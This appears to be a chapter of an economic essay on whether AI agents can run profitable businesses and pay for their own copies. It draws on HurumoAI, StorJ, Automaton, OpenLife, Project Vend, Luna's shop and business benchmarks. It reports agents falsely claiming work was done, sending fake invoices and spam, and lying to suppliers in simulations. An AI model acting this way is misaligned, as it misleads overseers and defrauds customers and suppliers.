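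In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a startup staffed almost entirely with AI agents. He wrote in *Wired* that the agents reported progress on work that had never happened, including user testing, so he had to check their status reports himself. They also needed someone to stop them. When he joked in a chat that their talk of hiking sounded like a company retreat, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning one and used up the $30 of credit he had bought. The time he spent finding out what the agents had really done was worth far more than the $30. This is one person's experience with the tools of 2025, and newer agents may well be more reliable.

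### What a copy is worth when people run out

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, compare an economy in which AI can work alone with one in which it can only give advice. Everyone in their model has a knowledge level z between 0 and 1, and every task has a difficulty drawn evenly from the same range. People succeed at a task if their knowledge exceeds its difficulty, so z is also the share of tasks they can do alone. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable "solver", and each request takes up a fraction t of the solver's time. With n workers, the solver receives n(1 − z) requests and has no time left when

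n = 1 / [t(1 − z)].

This is much like fan-out, but with knowledge in place of minutes. Halving the failure rate doubles how many workers one solver can support. If each request takes half a unit of the solver's time, one solver can support about 3.5 workers who can do 42.5% of tasks alone, about 13 who can do 85%, or 200 who can do 99%.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge, and assume there is far more computing available than human time. An extra autonomous agent always adds output, because it can take on tasks alone and complete a share of them equal to its knowledge level. An extra advice-only agent adds nothing, because everyone who wants an AI adviser already has one, so some of the computing sits idle and its price falls to zero. Total output is strictly higher with autonomous AI. When software cannot work without people, further copies are therefore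 worthless once everyone who would use one has one. Of the theoretical results on this question, this one comes closest to Omohundro's claim about copying.

Advice-only and autonomous AI benefit different workers. Suppose the AI can do 85% of tasks and a request takes half a unit of time. Under the model's zero-profit condition, a person who cannot do any task alone earns 0.85 units of output with an advice-only AI but 0.425 with an autonomous one. They earn less with the autonomous AI because a firm that uses it as an adviser has to pay what it could have earned by working alone. The most knowledgeable people generally do better with autonomous AI, which gives them cheap workers to support. A government that allowed AI only to advise would therefore give up some output for a more equal distribution of income.

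The model assumes that workers, human or AI, know when they are stuck. A shop agent that misreads a price list doesn't know it has made a mistake, so it doesn't ask for help. Experts then have to look for mistakes as well as answer requests, so each can look after fewer agents than the formula implies.

### The last hour of help

Removing human help also costs money, and the last of it is often the most expensive to remove. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that partial automation is often the cheapest option in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. AI systems improve with more data, training and computing, but each gain in accuracy costs more than the last. A firm should therefore stop improving the system when the next gain would cost more than the wages it saves, and leave the remaining work to people.

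They tested this on computer vision, where there is plenty of data on how accuracy rises with spending. They looked at 420 tasks, such as inspecting things by eye, in 263 occupations, and asked 3,778 people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be. For individual firms, automation made economic sense for work that accounted for about 11% of the wages paid for these tasks, and most of the savings came from partially automating tasks.

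The same reasoning applies to the supervised web shop. Suppose halving the help each shop needs costs $100,000, and each further halving costs twice as much as the one before.

| Help per shop per day | Cost of this step | Saving per shop per day | Days to pay back, 100 shops | Days to pay back, 1,000 shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 30 minutes | $100,000 | $20.00 | 50 | 5 |
| 30 to 15 minutes | $200,000 | $10.00 | 200 | 20 |
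| 15 to 7.5 minutes | $400,000 | $5.00 | 800 | 80 |
| 7.5 to 3.75 minutes | $800,000 | $2.50 | 3,200 | 320 |
| 3.75 to 1.9 minutes | $1,600,000 | $1.25 | 12,800 | 1,280 |

Each step costs twice as much as the one before and saves half as much, so it takes four times as long to pay back. An owner who wants the money back within a year would therefore keep some human help, stopping at 15 minutes if they have 100 shops and at just under four minutes if they have 1,000.

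Li and colleagues also find that many more tasks become worth automating when all the firms that do a task can share one AI service, and that firms that adopt the service usually automate most of the task. Copying and autonomy therefore reinforce each other. An owner with more shops can justify spending more to remove a minute of human help from each, and the next shop is cheaper to open because it needs less help. Omohundro thought rivalry would drive developers toward autonomy, but these savings would give even an owner with no rivals a reason to pursue it.

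The web shop's owner may not have to pay for all these steps. Li and colleagues studied systems that firms tune for their own tasks. They expect language models to follow the same pattern but have not shown that they do. An owner who rents a model gets some of the improvement whenever the developer releases a better one, but each shop would still pay $40 for every hour that required approvals take.

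## Agents that earn their keep and pay for their own copies

The owner of the web shops decides when to open another one and pays for it, whereas the agent Omohundro had in mind in 2013 would have done both by itself. Maxwell's *StorJ* (2011) described a website that stores files for bitcoin and uses its earnings to start more websites like itself. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent*, a forum user called julz suggested the general idea in 2011, and Maxwell developed the storage example in the same discussion.

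### Maxwell's storage agent

A customer sends StorJ a file and enough bitcoin to pay for a day of hosting and one download. Each further day and each download reduces the balance. When the balance runs out, StorJ blocks downloads, and it eventually deletes the file unless somebody adds more bitcoin. StorJ uses the income to rent its own server from a hosting company that accepts bitcoin, and adjusts its prices to its costs.

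Once StorJ has money to spare, it can start a child:

1. It rents space from another hosting company and installs a copy of itself there. If it has never used the company before, it pays only the minimum.
2. It runs a series of tests to check that the child works properly.
3. It sends customers to the child. At first their traffic passes through the parent, which can watch how the child treats them, and later they go to the child directly.
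4. It takes a share of the child's profit. If the child doesn't pay, or customers complain, the parent shuts it down and keeps the money.
5. When the child has a good enough record, the parent gives it control of its own funds, and it can start children of its own.

Maxwell didn't think the software of 2011 could do all this without people. StorJ couldn't install itself at an unfamiliar hosting company, so it would request installation scripts from people. Anyone offering a script would also invest slightly more than the full cost of starting the child. StorJ can't tell a good script from a bad one, but whoever wrote a bad script would lose money. If the child did well, the scriptwriter would get the investment back with interest. StorJ would also buy graphic design through Mechanical Turk and test each design on real customers. Bitcoin Wiki suggests showing a new design to 10% of users and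 having a mediator release the designer's pay only if the results improve.

Most of this work only has to happen once. A script for one hosting company would work for every later copy there, and all the copies could share a design that attracts customers. In the web shop example's terms, these payments mainly add to the build cost, F, and add little to h, the hours of help each copy needs per day. StorJ could therefore hire people and still be cheap to copy.

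Maxwell described paid file storage as "always in demand", so he seems to have worried more about finding hosts than customers. About fifteen years later, people who built such agents found it much easier to rent computing than to find anyone who would pay for the agents' work.

### Breaking even

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding when

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

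E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a day. The terms on the right are its running costs over the same period for the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts, in that order. If an agent succeeds on one attempt in four, it pays for three failed attempts per success, so C_retry is three times the cost of the successful attempt.

The autonomous web shop's running costs total $10 a day, and its revenue is $60 a day. The condition leaves out pay for human help because Qu and colleagues define these agents as needing no people. The supervised shop would have to add $40 a day for that help.

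Few real agents have such a comfortable margin. Qu and colleagues cite one that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $29 a day. They also cite a model, MiniMax M2.5, that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $24 a day. If the blogging agent had run nonstop at that price, it would have had less than $5 a day left for all its other costs.

An agent can also satisfy the condition and still go broke. Suppose it costs $10 a day to run and has a one in ten chance each day of landing a job that pays $110. It makes $11 a day on average, a dollar more than it spends. But if it starts with $100, there is a 35% chance that it will run out of money before its first job. Agents therefore need reserves, and paying for a copy reduces them, so an agent that copies itself as soon as it can afford to is more likely to fail.

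### Who gets the money

Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide revenue between a developer and the copies. With the web shop's surplus of $50 a day, a developer with a thousand shops would earn very different amounts under each.

| Arrangement | What happens to the surplus | Developer's income per day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent wallets | Each copy keeps what it earns | $0 |
| Shared wallet | All copies pay into one fund that the developer can draw on | Up to $50,000 |
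| Private wallets with a tax, here 20% | Each copy passes on part of its surplus once its savings reach a set level | $10,000 |

Only the shared wallet and the tax give a developer a financial reason to make copies. If the agents have independent wallets, the developer pays to build them and gets nothing back. Some people might still release such agents as an experiment, which Qu and colleagues compare to the early days of Bitcoin and the GNU free software project. But Omohundro's argument is about owners who copy for profit.

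Omohundro's own example fits that argument badly, because Maxwell's design has no owner and Omohundro added one. In Maxwell's design, a child pays its parent a share of its profit only until it has proved itself, and then it keeps all of it. Its investors get their money back with interest, but nobody owns the family of agents or collects its profits.

### How fast agents could multiply

Suppose each copy saves a fixed surplus of s dollars a day, its revenue r minus its running cost c, and that a new copy costs K dollars to start, including its reserve. A copy can then pay for another after

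T = K / s = K / (r − c)

days. If every copy does this, the number of copies doubles every T days, and N₀ copies become

N₀ × 2^(t/T)

after t days, counting only complete doublings. If a new web shop costs $500 to start, the autonomous version can pay for one every ten days. The table begins with a single shop and shows what happens if revenue per shop is lower.

| Revenue per shop per day | Surplus per day | Doubling time | Shops after one year |
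|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $50 | 10 days | 69 billion |
| $35 | $25 | 20 days | 262,144 |
| $20 | $10 | 50 days | 128 |
| $15 | $5 | 100 days | 8 |
| $11 | $1 | 500 days | 1 |
| $10 | $0 | never | 1 |

The supervised shop also has a surplus of $10 a day, so the number of supervised shops would double every 50 days and reach 128 in a year. An hour of human help a day cuts one shop's profit to a fifth, but it cuts the number of shops after a year by a factor of more than 500 million. This calculation, which Omohundro didn't do, makes human help look like a much bigger disadvantage than comparing one copy with another does.

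Sixty-nine billion shops would be more than eight for every person on Earth, and they could not all take in $60 a day. Revenue per shop would fall as copies multiplied, so growth would slow, gently at first and then very sharply. A drop in daily revenue from $60 to $59 adds about five hours to the doubling time, but a drop from $12 to $11 adds 250 days. A family of agents could therefore spread quickly through a rich market and then almost stop, even though every copy was still making a little money.

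Pooling the money speeds things up. If all the copies save into a shared wallet, they can start a new one whenever the fund reaches $500, and no money sits idle in half-full wallets. With many copies, the number grows at a rate of s/K per day, so the doubling time is

K × ln 2 / s,

or about 0.69 K/s. For the autonomous shop this is seven days instead of ten. A tax has the opposite effect. If the developer takes 20% of the surplus from the start, each shop keeps $40 a day and needs 12.5 days to pay for another. A developer therefore has to choose between income now and more shops later.

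Failures slow growth much more. If only one new copy in ten survives but all the older shops stay in business, the number of shops grows by 10% every ten days and takes about 73 days to double. If more than a tenth of the existing shops also go broke in those ten days, the number shrinks.

An owner with money doesn't have to wait for agents to earn enough to pay for their own copies. Self-funding takes 100 days to turn one shop into about a thousand, but someone with $500,000 could open a thousand at once. Lenders and investors would presumably pay for copies of an agent with a proven profit of $50 a day. Self-funding therefore matters most for agents that nobody else wants to fund, and an arms race between businesses doesn't require it.

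### Copies paid for by speculators

At least one project has produced agents that paid for their own copies. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied Spore.fun, which started in December 2024. Each of its agents launched a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble, and used the proceeds to rent computing power. An agent could create child agents once its coin reached a total value of $500,000. If the coin didn't reach that value in time, for example within 14 days, the agent had to shut itself down.

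The original agent had two children, and the next three generations numbered six, four and one. The average number of children per agent therefore rose from two to three, then fell to two-thirds and then to a quarter. By May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Early on, excitement about the coins drove demand, and buyers rushed in almost as soon as the first two children launched. But trading bots began buying up each new coin before ordinary buyers could, and the developers had to change the launch procedure more than once. The agents' income depended on people hoping to resell the coins at a higher price, not on selling something like file storage, and each new coin had to attract a new crowd. In a March 2026 version of their paper, Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind have relied on a single source of income, usually meme coins.

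### Automaton

Conway Research's *Automaton*, released on 18 February 2026, is the closest successor to StorJ. It is free software for running an agent that has to pay for its own computing. When money gets low, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. If it does well, it can rent another server, fund a child agent's wallet and write the child's instructions. Because the child has its own wallet, this is the independent arrangement, which gives the creator no automatic share.

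Automaton had over 18,000 registered agents within days, according to Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment*, a report for the crypto news site PANews. But the agents register an identity as part of the software's normal operation, whether or not they have any customers. The registrations therefore show that people were curious enough to start the program, but not that the agents could support themselves.

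Conway's founder, Sigil Wen, was supporting many of the agents financially. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports that he was loading server credit $1,000 at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. He expected most agents to fail and a few to do very well. He was vague about which were making money, and argued that an agent with a profitable strategy would keep it secret, as a human trader would. Blockworks' *Thursday links* put the first automaton's balance at $42.17 in the digital currency USDC, enough to keep the web shop running for four days. Meanwhile, speculators briefly valued a coin named after the project at more than $11 million.

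Users' reports are discouraging. In *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, the programmer vmxd describes a 14-day run of an agent whose sales pitch is nearly the same as Automaton's. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on model use and earned nothing. The goals included compiling lists of possible customers and writing a 265th batch of unsolicited proposals. vmxd thought the software was well made but that its makers had worked on the easy part, spending money. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, similarly complained that the whole project was generating garbage instead of solving people's problems.

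Another agent, Fortune Cat, ran on Conway's servers for more than 230 hours and started 371 child agents. Its own account, published by Tiphis in *Surviving as an AI Agent*, lists several ways to make money but no earnings. All 371 children had stopped, and the agent had about $7.61 of credit left. The children were short-lived workers that did tasks for their parent. They are better thought of as parts of one copy than as 371 new businesses, so a count of children can exaggerate how much an agent has multiplied.

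### OpenLife

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly the first twelve weeks of a continuing experiment with six agents, up to mid-June 2026. The researchers gave the agents no particular job except to keep themselves going. Each agent started with $600, and none earned enough to support itself before the money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers gave each agent an allowance of $15 a day.

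Early on, one agent wasted most of its daily budget by waking up every five minutes, at a cost of a few cents each time, and going back to sleep. The researchers fixed this by making it wake less often. The project also required a good deal of human work that the agents' budgets did not cover, including creating the agents' accounts and repairing failures.

The agent sami reported its own finances in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, on the blog samiopenlife. The $50 came from one contract in the second week, to build a bot for an early client. After that, sami tried writing for several websites and bidding for work on marketplaces for agents. Two sites closed its accounts, one marketplace rejected all its bids, and another never produced any jobs. All five of its possible sources of income had failed within 40 days.

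The $2,370 is probably too high, because it assumes $30 a day for 79 days, while the budget that Masumori and colleagues describe comes to only about $1,100 by that date. They count a $5 sale on day 85, when a stranger bought a book of sami's essays, as the first income an agent earned by itself, so the earlier $50 contract may have come through the researchers. Even with the lower cost and the full $50, sami covered less than 5% of its costs, compared with 600% for the web shop.

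Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their environment. Websites are designed for human users, and the agents had few ways to earn money. But the agents were also much worse at finding useful work than at doing work that someone gave them. This is a serious problem for a business that has to pay for its own copies, because copying an agent that has no customers doesn't bring in any.

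### Other trials

Other trials in 2026 went little better. *My AI Agent Finally Made Money* (agenthustler, 2026) reports that one agent made its first $6.74 on 7 April 2026, after 41 days and more than 200 runs. In August 2026 a developer in Poland gave an agent a server and 21.5 USDC and told it to pay for itself. After a month it had made 1.11 USDC, while the server cost about $10 a day, according to the developer's funding appeal on Manifund, *Can an AI agent pay for itself*.

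That agent was quite good at its work. It entered 50 contests for small paid tasks, had no entries rejected and came first twice, once against 128 people. It earned all its income from tasks people posted and never sold anything directly to a customer.

The developer then counted the buyers. Automaton and many other agents use x402, a standard that lets software pay for things over the web. On 21 August its registry had 15,155 listings, which together took in about $32,000 in 30 days. One gift card seller took in 68% of that, and the median listing made two cents a month. Even if all $32,000 had been profit before running costs, it would have supported only 107 agents at the web shop's $10 a day. Another marketplace had 290 agents offering services and had never recorded a contract.

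These trials are small, and the people who reported them are not a random sample. People with a profitable agent have good reason to keep it secret, as Wen pointed out, and the developer in Poland was asking for $8,000 to continue the count. OpenLife's agents also used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

But successful agents that copied themselves would be hard to hide for long. If one had started on the day Automaton came out and doubled every ten days, it would have had more than half a million copies by the end of August. Instead, the x402 registry shrank to 14,441 listings in the last ten days of that month. A profitable agent might sell its services elsewhere or trade in a market too small for many copies, so a few could have succeeded. But the registry's decline makes rapid, self-funded growth very unlikely so far.

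These agents seem to lack revenue more than cheap copying. Automaton can rent a server and start a child for a few dollars, as StorJ was supposed to, but K/s is of no use when s is negative. An agent that starts with customers, money and a human supervisor is more likely to make a profit.

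## Whether agents can run a business at a profit

Copying multiplies losses as well as profits. If the autonomous web shop took in $6 a day instead of $60, a thousand copies would lose $4,000 a day, and the owner would do best to run none. Omohundro's argument therefore holds only if the agent makes money. The self-funded agents of 2026 mostly didn't, but they had small budgets, few customers and little supervision. Better-equipped agents have had a better chance of making a profit.

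### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a tiny shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent called Claudius, which ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the office's messaging program. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The shop lost money, even though Claudius had helpers and a building full of customers from the start.

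Some of the losses came from poor judgment. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Other losses came from Claudius being too eager to please. Employees asked for tungsten cubes as a joke, and Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

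Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, after the team moved Claudius to newer models and gave it a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after the team added it, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The second agent ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

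People still did a lot of the work, including approving purchases, delivering goods, stacking shelves and getting the agents out of trouble. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids it. The reported profits don't appear to include the cost of this help. The chief executive agent set a revenue target of $15,000 for one quarter and a minimum margin of 50%. Meeting both exactly would have left about $82 a day, enough for two hours of help at the web shop's wage of $40 an hour.

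Claudius's results may also have improved partly because its customers were pushing less hard. Anthropic says its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. Agents did worse with reporters at the Wall Street Journal, for whom the experiment was still new. According to Futurism, the newsroom's agents started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

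Anthropic copied the business before it was reliably profitable, opening machines in New York and London because employees there felt left out. People will therefore sometimes copy an agent for fun or research, but only if someone is willing to cover the losses.

### Luna's shop

Andon Labs tried a larger experiment in April 2026. It leased a shop in San Francisco for three years at $7,500 a month, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, found painters, interviewed about 20 job applicants, ordered the stock and planned the shifts. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

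After about five months, a little over $60,000 was left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the shop's revenue at around $20,000, or $133 a day, and its AI bill at about the same. The rent alone is around $250 a day. According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, Luna had estimated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, so its revenue was roughly a quarter of what it needed.

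The true loss is probably larger than $40,000. If Luna started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and had $60,000 left, it spent $60,000. Five months' rent and the AI bill would take up $57,500 of that, leaving too little for decoration, stock and wages at $2,500, so Andon Labs must be paying for some things separately. If the AI bill is one of them, the loss is close to $60,000.

Luna also made choices that didn't help, such as ordering far too many scented candles and charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reported that the store had no price tags and that its prices seemed high even for San Francisco. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a September report of a shop with no customers and nothing useful to buy.

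Luna also needed a lot of human help beyond the store employees. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and acted only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for policies, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. The company also had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

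It is hard to know how much of the loss Luna caused. Many new gift shops run by people would lose money in their first five months at that rent, and Andon Labs did not open a second shop with a human manager for comparison. World Journal's *AI管理商店 最後人類員工也被炒了* describes the shop as an experiment and as clever marketing for Andon Labs, whose aim is not to profit from selling ordinary goods. Each copy of the shop would need its own lease and staff, so the business would be expensive to copy even if it made money. The trial is better evidence of an agent's business judgment than of the cost of copying a business.

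Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. Distill Intelligence reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, roughly $4,500, and says Mona lost money on one event in return for publicity. We can't tell from sales alone whether the café covers its rent and wages.

### Three days to make money

Online businesses are closer to what Omohundro had in mind, because opening a second one doesn't require a lease. In 2026 Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven leading models a computer, a bank account with $300 in it, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe, and told it to make as much money as possible in 72 hours (Build Fast with AI, 2026).

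None of the agents earned anything. codekk's *AI Daily Digest* (2026) reports that they spent about $3,200, of which around $2,800 went on running the models. That left only about $57 per agent spent on the businesses themselves. The computing came to $133 per agent per day, which matches Luna's bill. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in fake invoices after its email provider limited how much email it could send. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. Muse slept for more than 40 hours.

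Andon Labs ran a similar test with newer models at the end of November. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required each business to sell something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot, and to deliver it within 24 hours.

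All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, mainly because it spent little, including $65 per business on advertising. It didn't sell anything. Among the other businesses, Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503. Eight of the listed businesses made 11 sales between them and lost a total of $1,142, or about $104 per sale.

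Most businesses started by people would also be losing money after three days. Neither test included human competitors. The results are good evidence that today's agents can't make money almost immediately, but weak evidence about what they would earn in a year.

### Simulated businesses

Simulations can cover a year or more for little money, and the agents do better in them. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs one simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, haggle by email, keep the machine stocked and set prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

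The balance doesn't include the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports separately for three models. Subtracting that cost and the initial $500 from the balance gives a daily profit.

| Model | Balance after a year | Cost of running the model | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $38.92 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $37.87 |
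| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $22.63 |

These profits are of the same order of magnitude as the web shop's $50 a day, and the models cost between 28 cents and $2.22 a day to run. Luna probably costs so much more because running a real shop takes more work. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or 16 a day at most, while Luna works around the clock on emails, staff messages, bookkeeping and security cameras.

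Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, four times the best model's balance. The top score has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. But an owner doesn't need to wait that long to copy an agent, because each machine only has to cover its costs, and many models do that easily in the simulation.

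Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 finished with only $5,422. Some of the profit also came from behavior that might lead real suppliers to sue or stop dealing with the business. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it had been paying about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and kept goods they had never charged it for. However, Andon Labs says that GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest score, never lied, so a high simulated profit doesn't depend on cheating.

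Results are less encouraging in a harder simulation, *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), which puts an agent in charge of an imaginary software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large clients. It has to infer what customers want and how satisfied they are from sales records and social media. The simulation ends early if the company runs out of cash.

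Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended with more than $1 million in their best runs, and most of the other models struggled to avoid bankruptcy. None did as well as a simple fixed-rule program with no language model. Its writers probably knew the simulation well, so the comparison may be a little unfair to the agents. Still, if fixed rules can run a business, an owner could copy them for far less than the price of a language model.

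The average run matters more than the best run to someone deciding whether to make copies. An owner with a thousand copies would earn close to the average per copy, and would have to pay for the copies that went bankrupt as well as those that succeeded. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, and even the strongest failed to make a profit consistently. The published scores cover models from earlier in 2026, and later models may be more consistent.

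### Why the agents lose money

The failures in these trials have several causes, and they differ in how easily an owner could fix them across many copies.

Weak judgment and a tendency to be talked into bad deals are both faults in the agent. Luna showed weak judgment when it bought too many candles, as did Claudius when it ignored an easy profit of $85. An owner who fixes either fault can send the fix to every copy, as Anthropic did on a small scale when it made Claudius check its prices.

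Falling prices should partly solve the problem of high computing costs. Luna's computing costs of $133 a day would fall to about $10 in a year if prices kept dropping 13-fold annually, or to about $28 at the slower rate that Epoch AI found for older abilities. To get the full saving, Luna would have to stay at its present level of ability, which hasn't been good enough to make a profit. Even if computing were free, the shop's revenue would cover only about half its rent.

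Blocked accounts are harder to fix by copying, because each new business needs its own accounts. Qwen's email limit is one example, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a related problem when it refused to accept websites' terms of service. An agent may therefore lose access to services it needs, either by being too cautious to sign up or by behaving carelessly and getting banned. If a platform bans everything from one owner after one copy sends spam, running a thousand copies makes such a ban more likely.

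The hardest problem is finding customers. Claudius had a captive market, and in Vending-Bench 2 people walk past the machine and buy drinks if the price is right. The agents in the three-day trials had to get strangers to notice them, and almost nobody bought anything. The web shop's figures understate this difficulty, because its running costs of $10 a day leave little for advertising. If it had to spend another $50 a day on advertising to bring in its $60, it would make no profit, and each new copy would have to spend the same amount.

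### Is profit close?

There is a reasonable case that agents will soon be able to run a business at a profit. Project Vend went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within about a year, with better models and some fairly ordinary software. The best score on Vending-Bench 2 keeps rising, and GPT-6 Sol made about 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. If weak judgment and gullibility are the main obstacles, better models and stricter procedures may soon remove them.

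But the agents made these gains where they already had customers, and better judgment about stock and prices is worth little without them. Progress was much harder to see when the agents had to find customers themselves. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on Vending-Bench 2, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in five real businesses.

Finding customers is partly a skill, and copying an agent copies that skill, but it doesn't add buyers. A second shop with the same skill has to win new customers or take them from the first shop, and it may pay more for advertising because both are bidding for the same audience.

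Cheap copying does offer one way around this, because an owner can try many different ideas and close the businesses that fail. Most of the businesses can then lose money as long as a few do well. Suppose a new web shop costs $500 to start and a successful one makes $50 a day in profit. If one idea in ten works, the owner spends about $5,000 for each success and earns it back in 100 days. If only one in a hundred works, each success costs $50,000 and takes 1,000 days to pay back.

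The three-day trials can't rule out the better of these odds. They included 22 businesses in total, and if each had a one-in-ten chance of success, all 22 would still fail about 10% of the time. The failures also weren't fully independent, since each model in Andon Labs' test ran five of the businesses. So an owner who could afford to start a thousand might already find some winners. The owner could then reuse a winner's method if it worked for other products or in other towns. If it depended on one small group of buyers, the owner would have to search again for each new shop.

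The evidence so far suggests that finding customers is the larger obstacle. A year-long test in which agents sold to strangers and paid all their own costs could change that view, but the 2026 tests were far too short to do so.

### Businesses that come closest

People who use AI to build businesses are doing much better than agents alone. Nolan (2026) gives the example of Maor Shlomo, who built Base44, a service that creates software from a user's description. Base44 was bringing in nearly $1.5 million within a month of its launch in February 2025, and the website company Wix bought it for $80 million that June. Shlomo had already spent seven years building a company of more than 100 people, so he knew a good deal about choosing and selling a product. Base44 shows how few employees a business can now need, though a person was still running it.

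Some founders say they have gone further. The founder of Polsia, a platform for running autonomous companies, told Indie Hackers in *Growing a fully-autonomus business to a $500k/mo in 3 months* that Polsia had reached $4.5 million in annual revenue with no employees. He reported this revenue figure himself while promoting the company, and it doesn't show whether the companies that customers run on Polsia make money. He recommends posting such figures to attract attention, which suggests that he was doing some of the most important selling himself.

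Another founder, in Indie Hackers' *Building an autonomous business and closing in on $1M ARR*, says that AI could handle 70% of his company's dealings with customers, but people still held all the sales conversations. Only about one sales call in five led to a sale, and the staff had no time for more calls. The company changed the product so that customers could sign up without a call, rather than handing the calls to an agent. This removed a human task that would have grown with the business, but it worked only because enough people were already interested.

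Among businesses that agents run themselves, the office vending machine comes closest to a profit. It sells a narrow range of goods to people who pass it every day, and its agent can follow a checklist. An owner could put copies in a thousand offices without advertising, but a person would have to fill each machine. Half an hour of restocking a day at $40 an hour would use up $20 of the roughly $38 a day that GPT-6 Sol makes in the simulation. An online shop avoids that cost but has to find its own customers. Financial trading avoids both problems, because an exchange finds a buyer or seller for anyone who offers a good enough price.

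## What happens when many copies enter one market

The web shop example has assumed so far that every copy takes in $60 a day, however many others are open. Suppose instead that customers in this market spend $60,000 a day in total, after the cost of the goods, and spread it equally over all the shops. With N copies, each shop takes in

60,000 / N

dollars a day, which is still $60 when there are 1,000 copies. *Free entry* means that anyone may add a copy, so owners keep adding them until the last one makes no profit. A supervised shop costs $50 a day, so supervised shops stop paying at 1,200 copies. Autonomous shops cost $10 a day and stop paying at 6,000.

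| Copies in the market | Revenue per copy | Profit, autonomous | Profit, supervised | Human help a copy can afford per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $60 | $50 | $10 | 75 minutes |
| 1,200 | $50 | $40 | $0 | 60 minutes |
| 2,000 | $30 | $20 | −$20 | 30 minutes |
| 4,000 | $15 | $5 | −$35 | 7.5 minutes |
| 6,000 | $10 | $0 | −$40 | none |

Between 1,200 and 6,000 copies, only the autonomous shops survive. This can happen without anyone trying to ruin the supervised shops, which were profitable at 1,000 copies and became unprofitable only because other owners kept copying.

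Entry would probably stop well before 6,000 copies, because opening a shop also costs $500. An owner who wants to recover that within 100 days needs a profit of $5 a day, which a shop can earn only if there are no more than 4,000 copies.

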